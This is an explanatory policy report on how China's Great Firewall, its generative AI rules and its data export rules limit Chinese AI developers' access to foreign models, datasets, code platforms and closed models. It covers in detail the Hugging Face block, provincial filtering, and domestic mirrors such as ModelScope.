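# How China's Information Controls Affect Its AI Developers' Access to Foreign Data, Models and Tools

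## What the controls are and what an AI lab needs from abroad

China's information controls are the network filters, regulations and licensing rules the Chinese state uses to govern what people in mainland China can reach online, what online services may offer them, and what data may leave the country. The oldest date from the late 1990s. The controls affect AI developers because developers everywhere rely on shared material, much of it hosted on American websites. When a filter blocks a domain, engineers can't download code from it.

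Chinese developers build some of the strongest models in the world despite the controls, which makes the controls' effect hard to judge. The controls may do little harm, or they may have set Chinese labs back considerably without stopping them from doing well. The American government and American AI companies also restrict what Chinese users can access, so an engineer in Hangzhou may be unable to open ChatGPT because of a Chinese filter, OpenAI's terms of service, or both.

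### What a laboratory takes from outside

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune it for particular tasks on a smaller set of labelled examples. XJTLU's *The "Hidden Reefs" of Data Compliance* (2026), a legal commentary from Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, lists the usual sources of training data: material a company produces itself or crawls from the web, open datasets, purchased data, and user input. A Chinese company can buy data and collect user input at home, but it depends much more on foreign servers for crawled web data and open datasets.

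The domestic web is an imperfect substitute. Since 2016 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, has run yearly clean-up campaigns on Chinese platforms. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, points out that these campaigns shape the text from which models learn. They remove some material that many developers would filter out anyway, such as pornography. But they also target posts that question official accounts of history, so a model trained only on what remains learns from fewer such posts.

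Model weights are what training produces. A developer who has them can run the model, study it, or fine-tune it for a new purpose at a small fraction of the cost of starting over. In 2023, Chinese developers often built on LLaMA, a model family from the American company Meta, according to *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. That dependence has since shrunk. Jernite and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025 on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models and datasets, which China blocks. Fifteen were Chinese and four American. The count leaves out American companies that keep their weights private, and those companies have the strongest models.

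Labs use code libraries so they don't have to write everything themselves. PyTorch and TensorFlow, which came out of Meta and Google, handle the arithmetic of training and spread it across many chips. MERICS judged that losing the global research and software community would hurt Chinese AI much more than losing foreign capital, partly because Chinese developers rely on such frameworks. The Chinese government has backed substitutes, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. However, Chinese policymakers were worried that Washington might extend its export controls to open-source software, and were not preparing for their own filters to cut off access.

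Closed models, which users can reach only through the owner's servers, serve as tools. Programmers use them to write and check code, and a lab can train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Neither Anthropic's Claude nor OpenAI's GPT series officially supports users in mainland China, but Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that Chinese developers still want American models because they are better at coding.

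The value of papers and of contact with other researchers is harder to measure. Most AI papers are free online, and trying a published method takes only computing time. But researchers often don't publish their failed runs or the settings that made a method work, and that knowledge spreads through conversation, joint projects and people changing jobs. MERICS names Britain, Germany and France among China's top AI research partners outside the United States.

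A lab needs chips as well, of course, but chips are goods and fall under trade rules.

### Three kinds of control and the agencies behind them

China limits what comes in from abroad through the Great Firewall, a set of filtering systems at its network borders that block or disrupt connections to chosen foreign sites. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024), a large measurement study, describes centrally managed equipment spread across the border networks and traces the design to the Golden Shield, a police project of the late 1990s. On an ordinary connection, a student and a senior engineer face the same blocks because the filter acts on the site requested.

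Rules on public AI services govern what may go into a product. The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A company that offers a chatbot to the mainland public is responsible for the lawfulness of its training data and the underlying model. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also pass a security assessment and complete a filing (registration) with the CAC.

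The third kind of control covers data leaving China. A company that wants to send personal information abroad, or data that the state classes as "important", must follow one of several legal procedures unless an exemption applies. Jernite and colleagues note that companies can generally send other data abroad freely. These rules also affect the use of foreign closed models, since a programmer who pastes customer records into Claude, for example, is sending those records abroad.

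The CAC is involved in all of these controls. It polices online content, takes the filings and supervises data exports, while local governments and industry regulators draw up the catalogues of important data. Public documents are less clear about who operates the Great Firewall day to day. The encyclopedia article *Great Firewall* names the State Internet Information Office, which became the CAC, as its former operator. Article 20 of the Interim Measures suggests a division of labour, since it has the CAC notify "the relevant organs" when an AI service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, and those organs then take the technical measures.

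Other bodies that matter include the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses the telecom operators that carry the traffic. Both issued the Interim Measures jointly with the CAC and the authorities for economic planning, education, science and broadcasting.

The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, was not among the issuers, and its visible role has been to issue warnings. In June 2026 it published a notice about relays, which are resellers' servers that forward users' requests to foreign closed models. The ministry said some relays kept user data without adequate encryption, which meant sensitive material could be leaked or sold. Jiang reported that it also acknowledged that the market has legitimate operators.

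China may also limit foreigners' access to its best AI models. The Ministry of Commerce has held a month of meetings about this with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters. Such a rule would not directly change Chinese labs' access to foreign data, models and tools.

### Free in research, bound in the product

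The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

The exemption was added after the April 2023 draft, which covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public. The final text dropped the reference to developing, according to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). MERICS thinks the CAC relaxed its plans at least partly to help domestic developers at a time of rivalry with the United States. This is an inference about motive, but it fits Article 3, which gives development and security equal weight.

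Suppose a lab in Beijing trains an experimental model on a broad crawl of the foreign web. The Interim Measures do not apply while only the lab's own staff use the model. Once the lab puts the same model into a public app, it becomes a provider, and some of its duties cover work it did long before the launch. Article 7 covers both pre-training and later tuning, and requires data and base models to come from lawful sources. Article 19 requires the lab to explain where its training data came from when inspectors ask. If the lab refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend the service. The exemption therefore mainly helps labs that never intend to sell what they train. Any other lab has to keep separate models for research and release, or meet the stricter standard from the start.

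It is less clear whether the rules cover a company that sells only to other businesses through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. PwC reads the final text as covering only those who serve the public directly. But Article 22 defines providers to include those who supply services through programmable interfaces, and XJTLU concludes that the definition covers both the developers of the technology and the companies that run services on it. A developer that sells its model to an app maker could therefore get different advice from different lawyers.

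The exemption also leaves the rest of Chinese law in force. XJTLU calls it an obvious misunderstanding to think that a company exempt from the Interim Measures is also exempt from the data and privacy statutes. A university that trains a diagnostic model on patients' records needs those patients' consent or some other legal basis, even if nobody outside the university uses the model.

### Which side closed the door

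Restrictions from abroad often have the same effect on a Chinese user as restrictions from Beijing. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and updated the rules a year later. American AI companies also refuse to serve users in certain places. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports its API and warns that using the service from anywhere else can get an account blocked. Anthropic considers ownership as well as location. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that, under the policy in force since 12 November 2026, a company abroad is ineligible if its controlling owner is based in an unsupported region such as China.

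Governments can overrule the companies on who may use their models. In June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily disabled both worldwide. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal*). Any access Chinese users lost in this case was due to US policy, not Chinese policy.

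Both OpenAI and the Chinese government restricted access to ChatGPT in China. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT to users in China after launching it in November 2022, so local developers set up mirror sites that relayed the service. The Great Firewall blocked ChatGPT's domain on 2 March 2023, according to GFWeb measurements reported by Chiu (2024). This was more than five months before the Interim Measures took effect, so the block cannot have rested on Article 20. Developers could still reach OpenAI's models through the API until OpenAI closed that route in July 2024, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. From then on, neither lifting the Chinese block nor changing OpenAI's policy would alone have given Chinese programmers access to ChatGPT. Anyone estimating how much the Great Firewall sets back Chinese AI therefore cannot attribute the whole loss of ChatGPT to it.

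By contrast, China seems not to have blocked Claude. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) found that all 14 attempts by volunteers' devices to reach Claude's website from China between 12 and 25 April 2026 succeeded, while every attempt to reach ChatGPT's failed. The sample is small, and Voidly has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes a VPN (an encrypted connection that lets users get round such blocks). In June, Voidly (2026) listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Perplexity as the chatbots that China blocks, but not Claude. On this evidence, Anthropic's own restrictions were the main obstacle to Chinese programmers using Claude last spring.

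Employers can also block access. Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026, The News International reported. A formal ban doesn't stop everyone, however. According to EconoTimes, some users who went through Anthropic's identity checks with Chinese passports said their accounts had been closed, while others said they had kept access. These reports are anecdotal, and Anthropic had published no totals.

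### Four kinds of user

Chinese law distinguishes services mainly by whether they are public. Dividing users by what they need and what they can pay for helps show how the controls burden them.

A leading lab, such as Alibaba's or ByteDance's, needs every input on the list, and in the largest quantities. It can also afford lawyers, private international lines and offices abroad. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*), the kind of arrangement that Anthropic's ownership rule addresses. Because a leading lab runs public products, the Interim Measures apply to it in full. Complying with China's own controls is probably a bigger burden for it than getting research material despite them.

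A university group wants papers, model weights, datasets and colleagues from abroad. The Interim Measures mostly don't apply to it because it usually offers nothing to the public. But it has no overseas subsidiary to download material for it, and the export rules apply when it shares personal data with a foreign co-author. The Chinese government funds international collaboration even though its filters and data rules make it harder. In MERICS's research, 60 per cent of the disclosed funding cases for AI papers by European and Chinese co-authors involved Chinese government money.

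A start-up has a product to register but far less money than a leading lab, which can train its own base models. Start-ups often build on weights that someone else trained, so they depend heavily on which base models the regulator will accept.

Individual programmers have no service to file and little data that would count as important. They need code libraries and, increasingly, a closed model to help write software. Without a company line, they get around the Great Firewall with a VPN, a mirror or a relay, which exposes them to the leaks that the Ministry of State Security warned about. Each loss is small, such as an afternoon spent on a stalled download or a paid account that closes in the middle of a job, and seldom appears in financial records.

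## How the Great Firewall blocks developer platforms

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai runs a script that downloads a model from huggingface.co. The laptop has to look up the site's IP address, connect to it, send the site's name, and receive several gigabytes of files. The Great Firewall can interfere at any of these steps, and the error the programmer sees depends on which step fails.

### Where a request can fail

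The laptop first sends the site's name to a DNS resolver, a server that translates names into numeric addresses. Ordinary DNS queries are unencrypted. Hoang and colleagues describe how the firewall's equipment receives a copy of each query and sends back a false answer when the name is on a blocklist. The real answer still arrives, but the equipment is usually closer to the user than the resolver is, so the laptop receives the false answer first and uses it, and the script tries to download the model from the wrong machine.

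A programmer who knows the correct address can skip the lookup by entering it by hand, but this doesn't help if the firewall blocks the address itself. Hoang and colleagues list this technique in their conference slides as null-routing, in which routers discard all traffic to a chosen address. The laptop gets no reply, and the connection eventually times out.

If the connection opens, the laptop must name the site it is requesting, because one server can host many. On an encrypted connection, the name goes in the Server Name Indication (SNI), a field in the opening message that anyone along the route can read. When the firewall detects a name on its blocklist in that field, it sends forged "reset" packets to the laptop and the server. Each machine then closes the connection as if the other had ended it.

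After the firewall blocks a request, it continues to disrupt traffic between the same user and the same port on the server. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib and colleagues, 2025) recorded 180 seconds of this disruption. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) found that, for some domains, the firewall silently dropped such traffic for up to 350 seconds. During this time, a request for a permitted site on the same server can also fail.

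The filters use different blocklists. Hoang and Feamster put the average monthly list at about 528,000 domains for unencrypted web traffic, 247,000 for DNS and only 24,000 for encrypted traffic. They think the last list is short because encrypted connections take more computing power to inspect, so the censors reserve that filter for the sites they most want to block. Users can often reach a site missing from the encrypted list by typing its address and specifying an encrypted connection.

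The firewall's filtering has adapted as the web has moved to encryption. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026 conference paper) describes how the firewall first filtered unencrypted DNS and web traffic and later added SNI filtering. Most recently, filtering has extended to QUIC, a faster protocol first developed by Google that carried over 30 per cent of web requests in 2024, by one estimate. QUIC encrypts even the opening message of a connection, but any equipment on the route can work out the key from values that the user's device sends unencrypted.

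*Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, by Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, found that the firewall has blocked QUIC connections by site name since 7 April 2024. It decrypts the opening message, checks the site name against a separate QUIC blocklist, and drops the user's later packets for three minutes if the name is listed. In the paper's tests, more than 90 per cent of blocked connections were cut off within one second. Decryption takes a lot of computing power, and the filter catches fewer connections when traffic is heavy. It also couldn't reassemble an opening message split across two packets, which Chrome began to send in September 2024. A blocked site may therefore load in one browser but fail in a script on the same laptop.

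Researchers can detect and count forged answers and resets because the real server never sent those packets. A slow download contains no such evidence, so its cause is harder to identify. Hoang and colleagues mention that so much traffic crosses China's border that many packets may get lost. Computers have to resend lost packets, which slows downloads. A programmer who gets 50 kilobytes a second from a foreign server usually can't tell whether anyone slowed the connection deliberately.

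Some failures are caused by Chinese cloud providers rather than the firewall. Hoang and Feamster found that the cloud services of Alibaba and Tencent redirected unencrypted requests for domains without a Chinese hosting licence to a warning page. The firewall can also cut off sites that are not on its blocklists. On 20 August 2025, it blocked traffic on port 443, which encrypted websites normally use, regardless of the site requested. The post *中国防火长城 (GFW) 已具备QUIC SNI审查能力*, by GFW Report, a group that studies the firewall, describes this as an anomaly that caused massive disruption.

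### Provincial filters

In August 2023, people in Henan, a province in central China, began to report that they couldn't open sites that worked elsewhere. Wu and colleagues rented servers in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, and found a second filter there, two network steps closer to the user than the national one. It inspected traffic leaving the province, including traffic to other parts of China. Until recently, researchers had assumed that users everywhere in China faced much the same blocks.

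In one test of 10,000 popular domains, the national firewall blocked about 479 on connections to servers abroad from Chinese cities other than Zhengzhou. Connections from Zhengzhou also passed through a Henan provincial filter, and the two filters together blocked 594. The gap was much wider over a longer period and a larger set of domains. Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025) reports that, in the same research, the Henan filter blocked 4.2 million domains and the national firewall 741,542. Much of the excess came from crude rules, such as one that at times blocked every domain ending in .com.au, which most Australian businesses use.

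The Henan filter is also easier to evade. It acts only on packets whose headers are exactly 20 bytes long, the minimum length. Wu and colleagues found that only about a fifth of packets on an American university network had headers of that length, so the filter may miss most of the connections it targets. A developer in Zhengzhou could see a download fail and then succeed a minute later without changing anything.

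It is unclear how far provincial filtering has spread. Wu and colleagues found no sign of it in six other cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. But a network engineer in Hebei, the province around Beijing, told Radio Free Asia that Hebei, Tibet and Xinjiang had run similar systems for at least four years. The tests don't contradict the engineer, because none of the six cities is in those regions. Nobody has published measurements confirming the account, though. Even in Henan, the researchers could test only one telecom operator.

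### The Hugging Face block

Hugging Face, a New York company founded in 2016, tried to attract Chinese users before China blocked it. It opened an account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat in November 2022, started a Chinese-language blog in April 2023 and appointed a head for China, who spoke at a government-sponsored AI conference in Shanghai that July. *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, an article by the pseudonymous L-Squared in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes these efforts.

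On 8 May 2023, a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, reported that Hugging Face wouldn't load. Service soon resumed, but by 12 September it had failed again, and it didn't come back.

The most popular reply in the Zhihu thread came from a senior engineer in Beijing who called himself Johnson7788. He posted almost daily from 12 September to 8 October about trying to get the site restored. After contacting the company and testing the network, he concluded on 19 September that the CAC had imposed the block, which he called "self-castration". On 30 September he wrote to China's cybersecurity emergency response centre that training models had become almost impossible. He also rang several government offices, but each referred him to another. When he asked the chatbot on the national government services platform which department was responsible, it replied that the question was too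 profound. His answer had about 1,000 upvotes when it became inaccessible to Zhihu readers in mid-October.

Hugging Face confirmed on 20 October that it was having accessibility issues in China. Its spokesperson said that "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now" (Matsakis, 2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*).

According to Chiu, data from GFWeb, a measurement system that Hoang and colleagues built, show that China blocked huggingface.co on 7 May 2023, the day before the first complaint on Zhihu. GFWeb sends packets containing site names between the researchers' own servers on either side of the border and records any forged resets that come back. It tested 1.02 billion domain names over 20 months.

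That date is hard to reconcile with the site's return soon afterwards. Officials may have lifted the block and reimposed it by September. Or the site's name may at first have been only on the list for unencrypted traffic, which would have let most visitors through. Chiu does not say which filter the May date refers to.

Hugging Face's second domain, hf.space, hosts small applications that let visitors try a model in the browser. An undated thread on the company's forum, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, cites reports that the domain stayed reachable long after the main site was blocked, then became unreachable on many Chinese networks. According to the thread, no formal measurement supports these reports.

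### Possible reasons for the block

The Chinese government has never explained the block on Hugging Face. The most common guess, which both L-Squared and Matsakis suggest, is that the site broke the Interim Measures by letting the Chinese public try unregistered AI models. A doctoral student at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued on Zhihu that the site plainly didn't comply and that regulators should have acted sooner. The September outage is consistent with this explanation, since it came within a month of the rules taking effect on 15 August. But the rules could explain the May block only if officials were already acting on the draft published in April.

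Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Chiu that the Communist Party is sensitive to any platform for generating content that it doesn't control. In GFWeb's data, most of the AI sites China blocks either appear to use ChatGPT's technology or edit images and video. Hugging Face hosts models with similar functions, and hf.space is where visitors without programming skills could most easily use them. Officials apparently left hf.space open for a long time, which is odd if they were mainly worried about what the public might generate.

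L-Squared suggests that pushing developers towards Chinese platforms may have been a secondary motive for the block. The Chinese government had already awarded a contract for a domestic code repository in 2020, and Article 6 of the Interim Measures encourages domestic AI infrastructure. But no known document connects this policy to the block.

The dates fit better with a less deliberate block. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told Chiu that the authorities seem to apply their existing censorship routines to AI, blocking the sites with the most traffic first and then others in batches as they find them. China blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, along with dozens of alternative chatbots and sites built on its technology. Hugging Face, blocked in May, may simply have been the next well-known AI site on the list. Daum also thinks that batches usually result from a decision by CAC officials, which supports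 Johnson7788's conclusion about who was responsible. Network tests alone could not have proved that conclusion, because they can show where a connection fails but not who ordered the block.

### Why GitHub has fared better

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts much of the world's open-source code. China blocked it in 2013, and the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee publicly criticised the decision. China later lifted the block. According to L-Squared, GitHub avoided a permanent ban because it was important to Chinese programmers, though temporary blocks continued. In mid-October 2023, GitHub again became unreachable without a VPN, but it was back by 18 October.

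Interconnect's *China May Stay Permanently Behind the US in Generative AI* was written by a former leader of GitHub's global expansion strategy, who was shocked that China had blocked Hugging Face, because it had left GitHub accessible despite earlier attempts to block it.

Encryption makes it hard to censor only part of a site like GitHub. The firewall can block a single page on an unencrypted site by its content, but on an encrypted site it can detect the name github.com and not which project the user has opened. To remove one document, censors have to block every project on the site or persuade GitHub to take the document down. Matsakis points out that many Chinese developers couldn't do their jobs without the code stored there. Blocking GitHub would therefore hurt banks, phone makers and government contractors as well as AI labs.

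Hugging Face uses encryption too, but in 2023 far fewer people depended on it. According to L-Squared, researchers at companies and universities could also usually use a VPN legally. The most influential users could therefore still reach the site, which may have weakened any pressure to unblock it. Individual programmers and beginners had the most to lose from the block.

The Great Firewall can block a site even if it is essential to programmers. Software companies around the world rely on Docker's tools, which let developers package a program with everything it needs to run. Wu and colleagues found in July 2024 that China was blocking docker.com.

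### What is open today

The firewall breaks the connection before any page loads, whereas a provider's own refusal to serve Chinese users usually appears at sign-up. When ChatGPT was new, Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, noted that Chinese users could load the site but couldn't sign up because OpenAI required a phone number from a supported country.

Tests from outside China can also miss blocking. Of the 10,000 domains that Wu and colleagues tested, 68 triggered the firewall only on connections that started inside China. These included docker.com and google.com, so a researcher testing from California would have concluded that neither was blocked.

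No recent test settles whether China blocks Hugging Face. Voidly's *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?* showed no verdict on 30 November 2026 because the company had paused its checks. Alibaba Cloud's help page *Pull models and images from outside China*, updated in March, warns customers that they may have trouble downloading from huggingface.co and docker.io, and recommends a paid service that fixes the problem. *25:【HuggingFace】model下载超级慢 / ConnectionError → 国内镜像 & hf.co缓存*, by the Chinese developer 安全风信子 (2026), describes very slow downloads and connection errors. The slow downloads suggest that the block is uneven, since a connection that the firewall resets delivers no data.

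| Platform | Main use for developers | Status | Latest evidence | Who restricts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Models and datasets | Blocked or unreliable | March 2026, Alibaba Cloud | China |
| GitHub | Code | Open with interruptions | October 2023, Matsakis | China, at times |
| Docker Hub | Packaged software | Unreliable; docker.com blocked | March 2026, Alibaba Cloud; July 2024, Wu and colleagues | China, for docker.com |
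| Google Scholar | Finding papers | Probably blocked, as part of google.com | July 2024, Wu and colleagues | China |
| Google Colab | Running code on Google's machines | Probably blocked, as part of google.com | July 2024, Wu and colleagues | China |
| YouTube | Lectures, video data | Blocked | July 2024, Wu and colleagues | China |
| Wikipedia | Reference, training text | Probably blocked | 2024, an illustration in Hoang and Feamster, not a test result | China |
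| arXiv | Papers | Unverified | – | – |
| Kaggle | Datasets, competitions | Unverified | – | – |
| PyPI | Python code packages | Unverified | – | – |
| Reddit | Discussion, training text | Unverified | – | – |

The entries for Scholar and Colab are inferred from their addresses, which end in google.com, because the firewall's rules often cover every address under a blocked name. The GitHub entry is the oldest, and the site's reliability may have changed since. There is no sign in this evidence that a provider has closed any of these platforms to China, and Voidly's list of provider restrictions doesn't include Hugging Face.

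The block hasn't kept Chinese labs from publishing on Hugging Face. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the site's downloads. The platform has become much harder to do without. It held over 200,000 models when China blocked it and more than 3 million in September 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia announced it was buying the company (Axios, *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026).

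### How one blocked address breaks a build

Much of the traffic to developer platforms comes from programs rather than people. One example is a build, an automated process that assembles software from its parts, often on an unattended server. A typical AI build downloads a packaged operating system from Docker Hub, installs Python packages from PyPI and then loads a model from Hugging Face. A person who can't open a web page notices at once and can try another route, but a build normally stops if any of these downloads fails.

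The programmer may not know which sites the build contacts. To load a model, the code usually calls a function named from_pretrained with the model's name but no web address. Hugging Face's own library supplies the address by default, an arrangement that noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* calls a dependency on a single hub. Other libraries call the same function internally. A company can therefore depend on huggingface.co without the address appearing in the code its staff wrote.

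How a build fails depends on how the firewall interferes. A forged reset produces an error within seconds, and the log shows which address failed. If the firewall silently drops the packets, the build may hang until it times out, and the log may show only the timeout. A build may also succeed on a developer's laptop that has a VPN or a previously downloaded copy of the model, then fail on the company's server. In Henan, it may fail because of a filter that doesn't affect colleagues in Shanghai.

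VPNs don't always solve the problem. In *Huggingface not accessible to china*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, one user reported trying about a dozen VPN servers without success before connecting with a New Zealand SIM card. A foreign SIM card may be enough for one person downloading a dataset, but it isn't a practical way to connect a build server.

Programmers have found more elaborate workarounds. One method used GitHub's servers to download models from Hugging Face, package them as Docker images and upload them to Docker Hub, where people in China could download them. The instructions included another workaround for readers who couldn't reach Docker Hub either.

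The usual fix is to point the library at a mirror. For MindNLP, an AI library that downloads from Hugging Face, *Use mirror to download models and datasets* tells users to do this by changing a setting called HF_ENDPOINT. This one-line change redirects only the downloads from Hugging Face. The packaged operating system and the Python packages come from other sites, each with its own setting.

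## Mirrors and Chinese substitutes for foreign platforms

A mirror only helps developers if it has the file they need or can fetch it from abroad. Some mirrors copy a whole collection on a schedule, while others fetch a file when a user first asks for it and keep it for later users.

### Scheduled and on-demand copies

*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) explains that mirrors of PyPI, the main store of Python packages, periodically synchronise their packages with PyPI's. Users of Chinese mirrors download from a server inside China, which keeps working even if the link abroad fails. But a package released in the morning may not reach the mirror until that night. Some mirroring software also doesn't pass on deletions, so a package that PyPI has removed can stay on the mirror for a long time.

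Full copies take a lot of disk space, so operators have to choose what to carry. In December 2025, the mirror at Huazhong University of Science and Technology began copying software releases from GitHub, but only for three projects (Liu, 2025, *Mirror Change Notification*). The mirror lost two drives around September 2026. Its maintainer reported in Liu's *Mirror Site Disk Recovery* that some copies stopped updating and users found corrupted files.

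An on-demand mirror fetches files when people request them, so it doesn't need to store the collection in advance and can offer a file released a minute ago. SJTUG, the Linux user group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ran one for Docker Hub. SJTUG's *docker-registry* describes this mirror as a reverse proxy, a server that passes requests on to the original site. The first person to request a file from an on-demand mirror has to wait for it to cross the border, and nobody can get new files if the mirror's connection to the original site fails. The mirror also sends many people's requests from only a few addresses, so it may exceed any limit the original site sets on requests per address.

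Neither method reproduces everything on a site like Hugging Face. Some models there are gated, so users must log in and accept the publisher's conditions before downloading them. HF-Mirror, the best-known Chinese mirror of the site, doesn't support logins, for account security. Users have to apply for access on Hugging Face's own website, get an access token there, and then use it to download through the mirror. Another mirror, Sufy's *Huggingface 镜像站*, has the same rule. A programmer who wants a gated model such as Meta's Llama 2 therefore has to get past the Great Firewall at least once before downloading it from either mirror.

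Without a login, users can't upload models through the mirror or post questions on a model's discussion page. Hosted demos run on Hugging Face's computers, so copying files doesn't reproduce them. Some datasets come with scripts that download from a fixed address, and users have to change that address by hand.

### Where Chinese developers get models

HF-Mirror's operators describe it as a public-benefit project and ask for donations. It covers models and datasets, but it can be unreliable. The developers of pyVideoTrans, a video translation program that uses the mirror by default, warn of timeouts, failed downloads and request limits.

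ModelScope, by contrast, is a separate platform where developers publish models directly. Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional association, started it in November 2022, six months before China first blocked Hugging Face. By April 2026 it had over 170,000 models, nearly 30,000 datasets and 25 million users, according to its own report, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million models, 500,000 datasets and 13 million users that March. The two platforms may count users differently, and ModelScope attracts people with free computing as well as files.

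Earlier counts show how quickly ModelScope has grown. They come from L-Squared, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025), and *Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of malicious code on model-sharing sites.

| Date | Models on ModelScope | Models on Hugging Face | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 1,000 (July) | Over 200,000 (October) | L-Squared |
| July 2024 | 5,749 | 752,269 | *Models Are Codes* |
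| July 2025 | Over 70,000 | – | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| Spring 2026 | Over 170,000 (April) | Over 2 million (March) | Dai and colleagues; Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had about 130 times as many models as ModelScope in July 2024 and about 12 times as many in spring 2026. It still had more models tagged for Alibaba's Qwen family (over 200,000) than ModelScope had in total.

These totals overstate what Chinese developers miss. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. A Chinese host with only those 200 could meet about half the demand. ModelScope carries well-known foreign models. In July 2025, it announced that it had added Google's Gemma 3n, and another of its bulletins that month listed Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning and Hugging Face's own SmolLM3.

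The shortage of datasets is probably more serious. Hugging Face had 26,991 robotics datasets in 2025, almost as many as ModelScope had on all subjects the following spring. A lab that wants recordings of robots at work has far fewer to choose from on ModelScope.

ModelScope has also attracted models from its owner's competitors. In 2023, L-Squared wrote that Chinese companies seemed reluctant to put their models on a competitor's platform. Baidu's rival site, AI Studio, had the further drawback of requiring contributors to use Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework rather than the more common PyTorch. Dai and colleagues now list Baidu and Tencent among the companies that publish on ModelScope, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

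### Code hosts and package mirrors

Gitee, the main Chinese alternative to GitHub, had over 10 million users and 25 million code repositories by the end of 2022. It was much less important for AI: when L-Squared searched for "Llama" in October 2023, Gitee returned about 200 results and Hugging Face over 9,000. Qwen has since taken over much of Llama's role as a base for other models, with more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026, so a search for "Llama" would now be a weaker measure of either site's importance for AI.

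Universities and cloud companies run most of the well-known package mirrors. A student association called TUNA runs Tsinghua University's mirror with support from the university's IT centre. The facial-recognition company Megvii donated a storage server (Zheng, 2023, *镜像站维护通知*). Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also have mirrors. For ordinary Python packages, these mirrors are almost complete substitutes.

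The main danger is that mirrors may still carry malicious packages that PyPI has deleted. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* found many malicious packages on mirrors around the world, especially Chinese ones, including Tsinghua's, Alibaba's and Tencent's. More recently, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found over 4,500 malicious packages on major mirrors, but only a few on Alibaba's and Huawei's. Attackers often give such packages names that closely resemble those of popular packages, so a programmer who mistypes a name can install malware from a mirror long after PyPI removed it.

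The same paper also suggests that China does not fully block PyPI. It found that 8.4 per cent of the downloads of newly discovered malicious packages in Google's records of PyPI traffic came from China. Mirrors may have made some of these downloads, but they too had to reach PyPI.

### What a slow link costs

A model's download size is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes needed to store each one. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Downloading it takes about 23 minutes at 100 megabytes per second, about 39 hours at 1 megabyte per second, and more than a month at 50 kilobytes per second.

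Most downloads are much smaller. According to Hugging Face, the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, which at two bytes each takes about 14 minutes at 1 megabyte per second. Moonshot's Kimi K2, among the largest models, has a trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, it takes 11.6 days at the slow speed and under three hours at the fast one.

A student trying out a small model therefore loses little time, but a team comparing five foreign models of 70 billion parameters could wait eight days on the slow link. A well-organised lab can download each model once and copy the files between its own machines. The delay comes at the start of a project, and a fast mirror removes most of it.

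### The Docker Hub closures

In 2024, Chinese regulators closed some of the mirrors developers relied on. The University of Science and Technology of China had opened a mirror of Docker Hub in May 2015, according to USTC Mirrors (2015). Users could download packaged software (known as images) from it but not upload any. The mirrors became more important in mid-May 2023, when Docker Hub's website became inaccessible from China within days of the first block on Hugging Face. The Docker Hub date comes from *Does Docker Hub Work in China?*, a guide by AppInChina, which sells services to foreign software firms.

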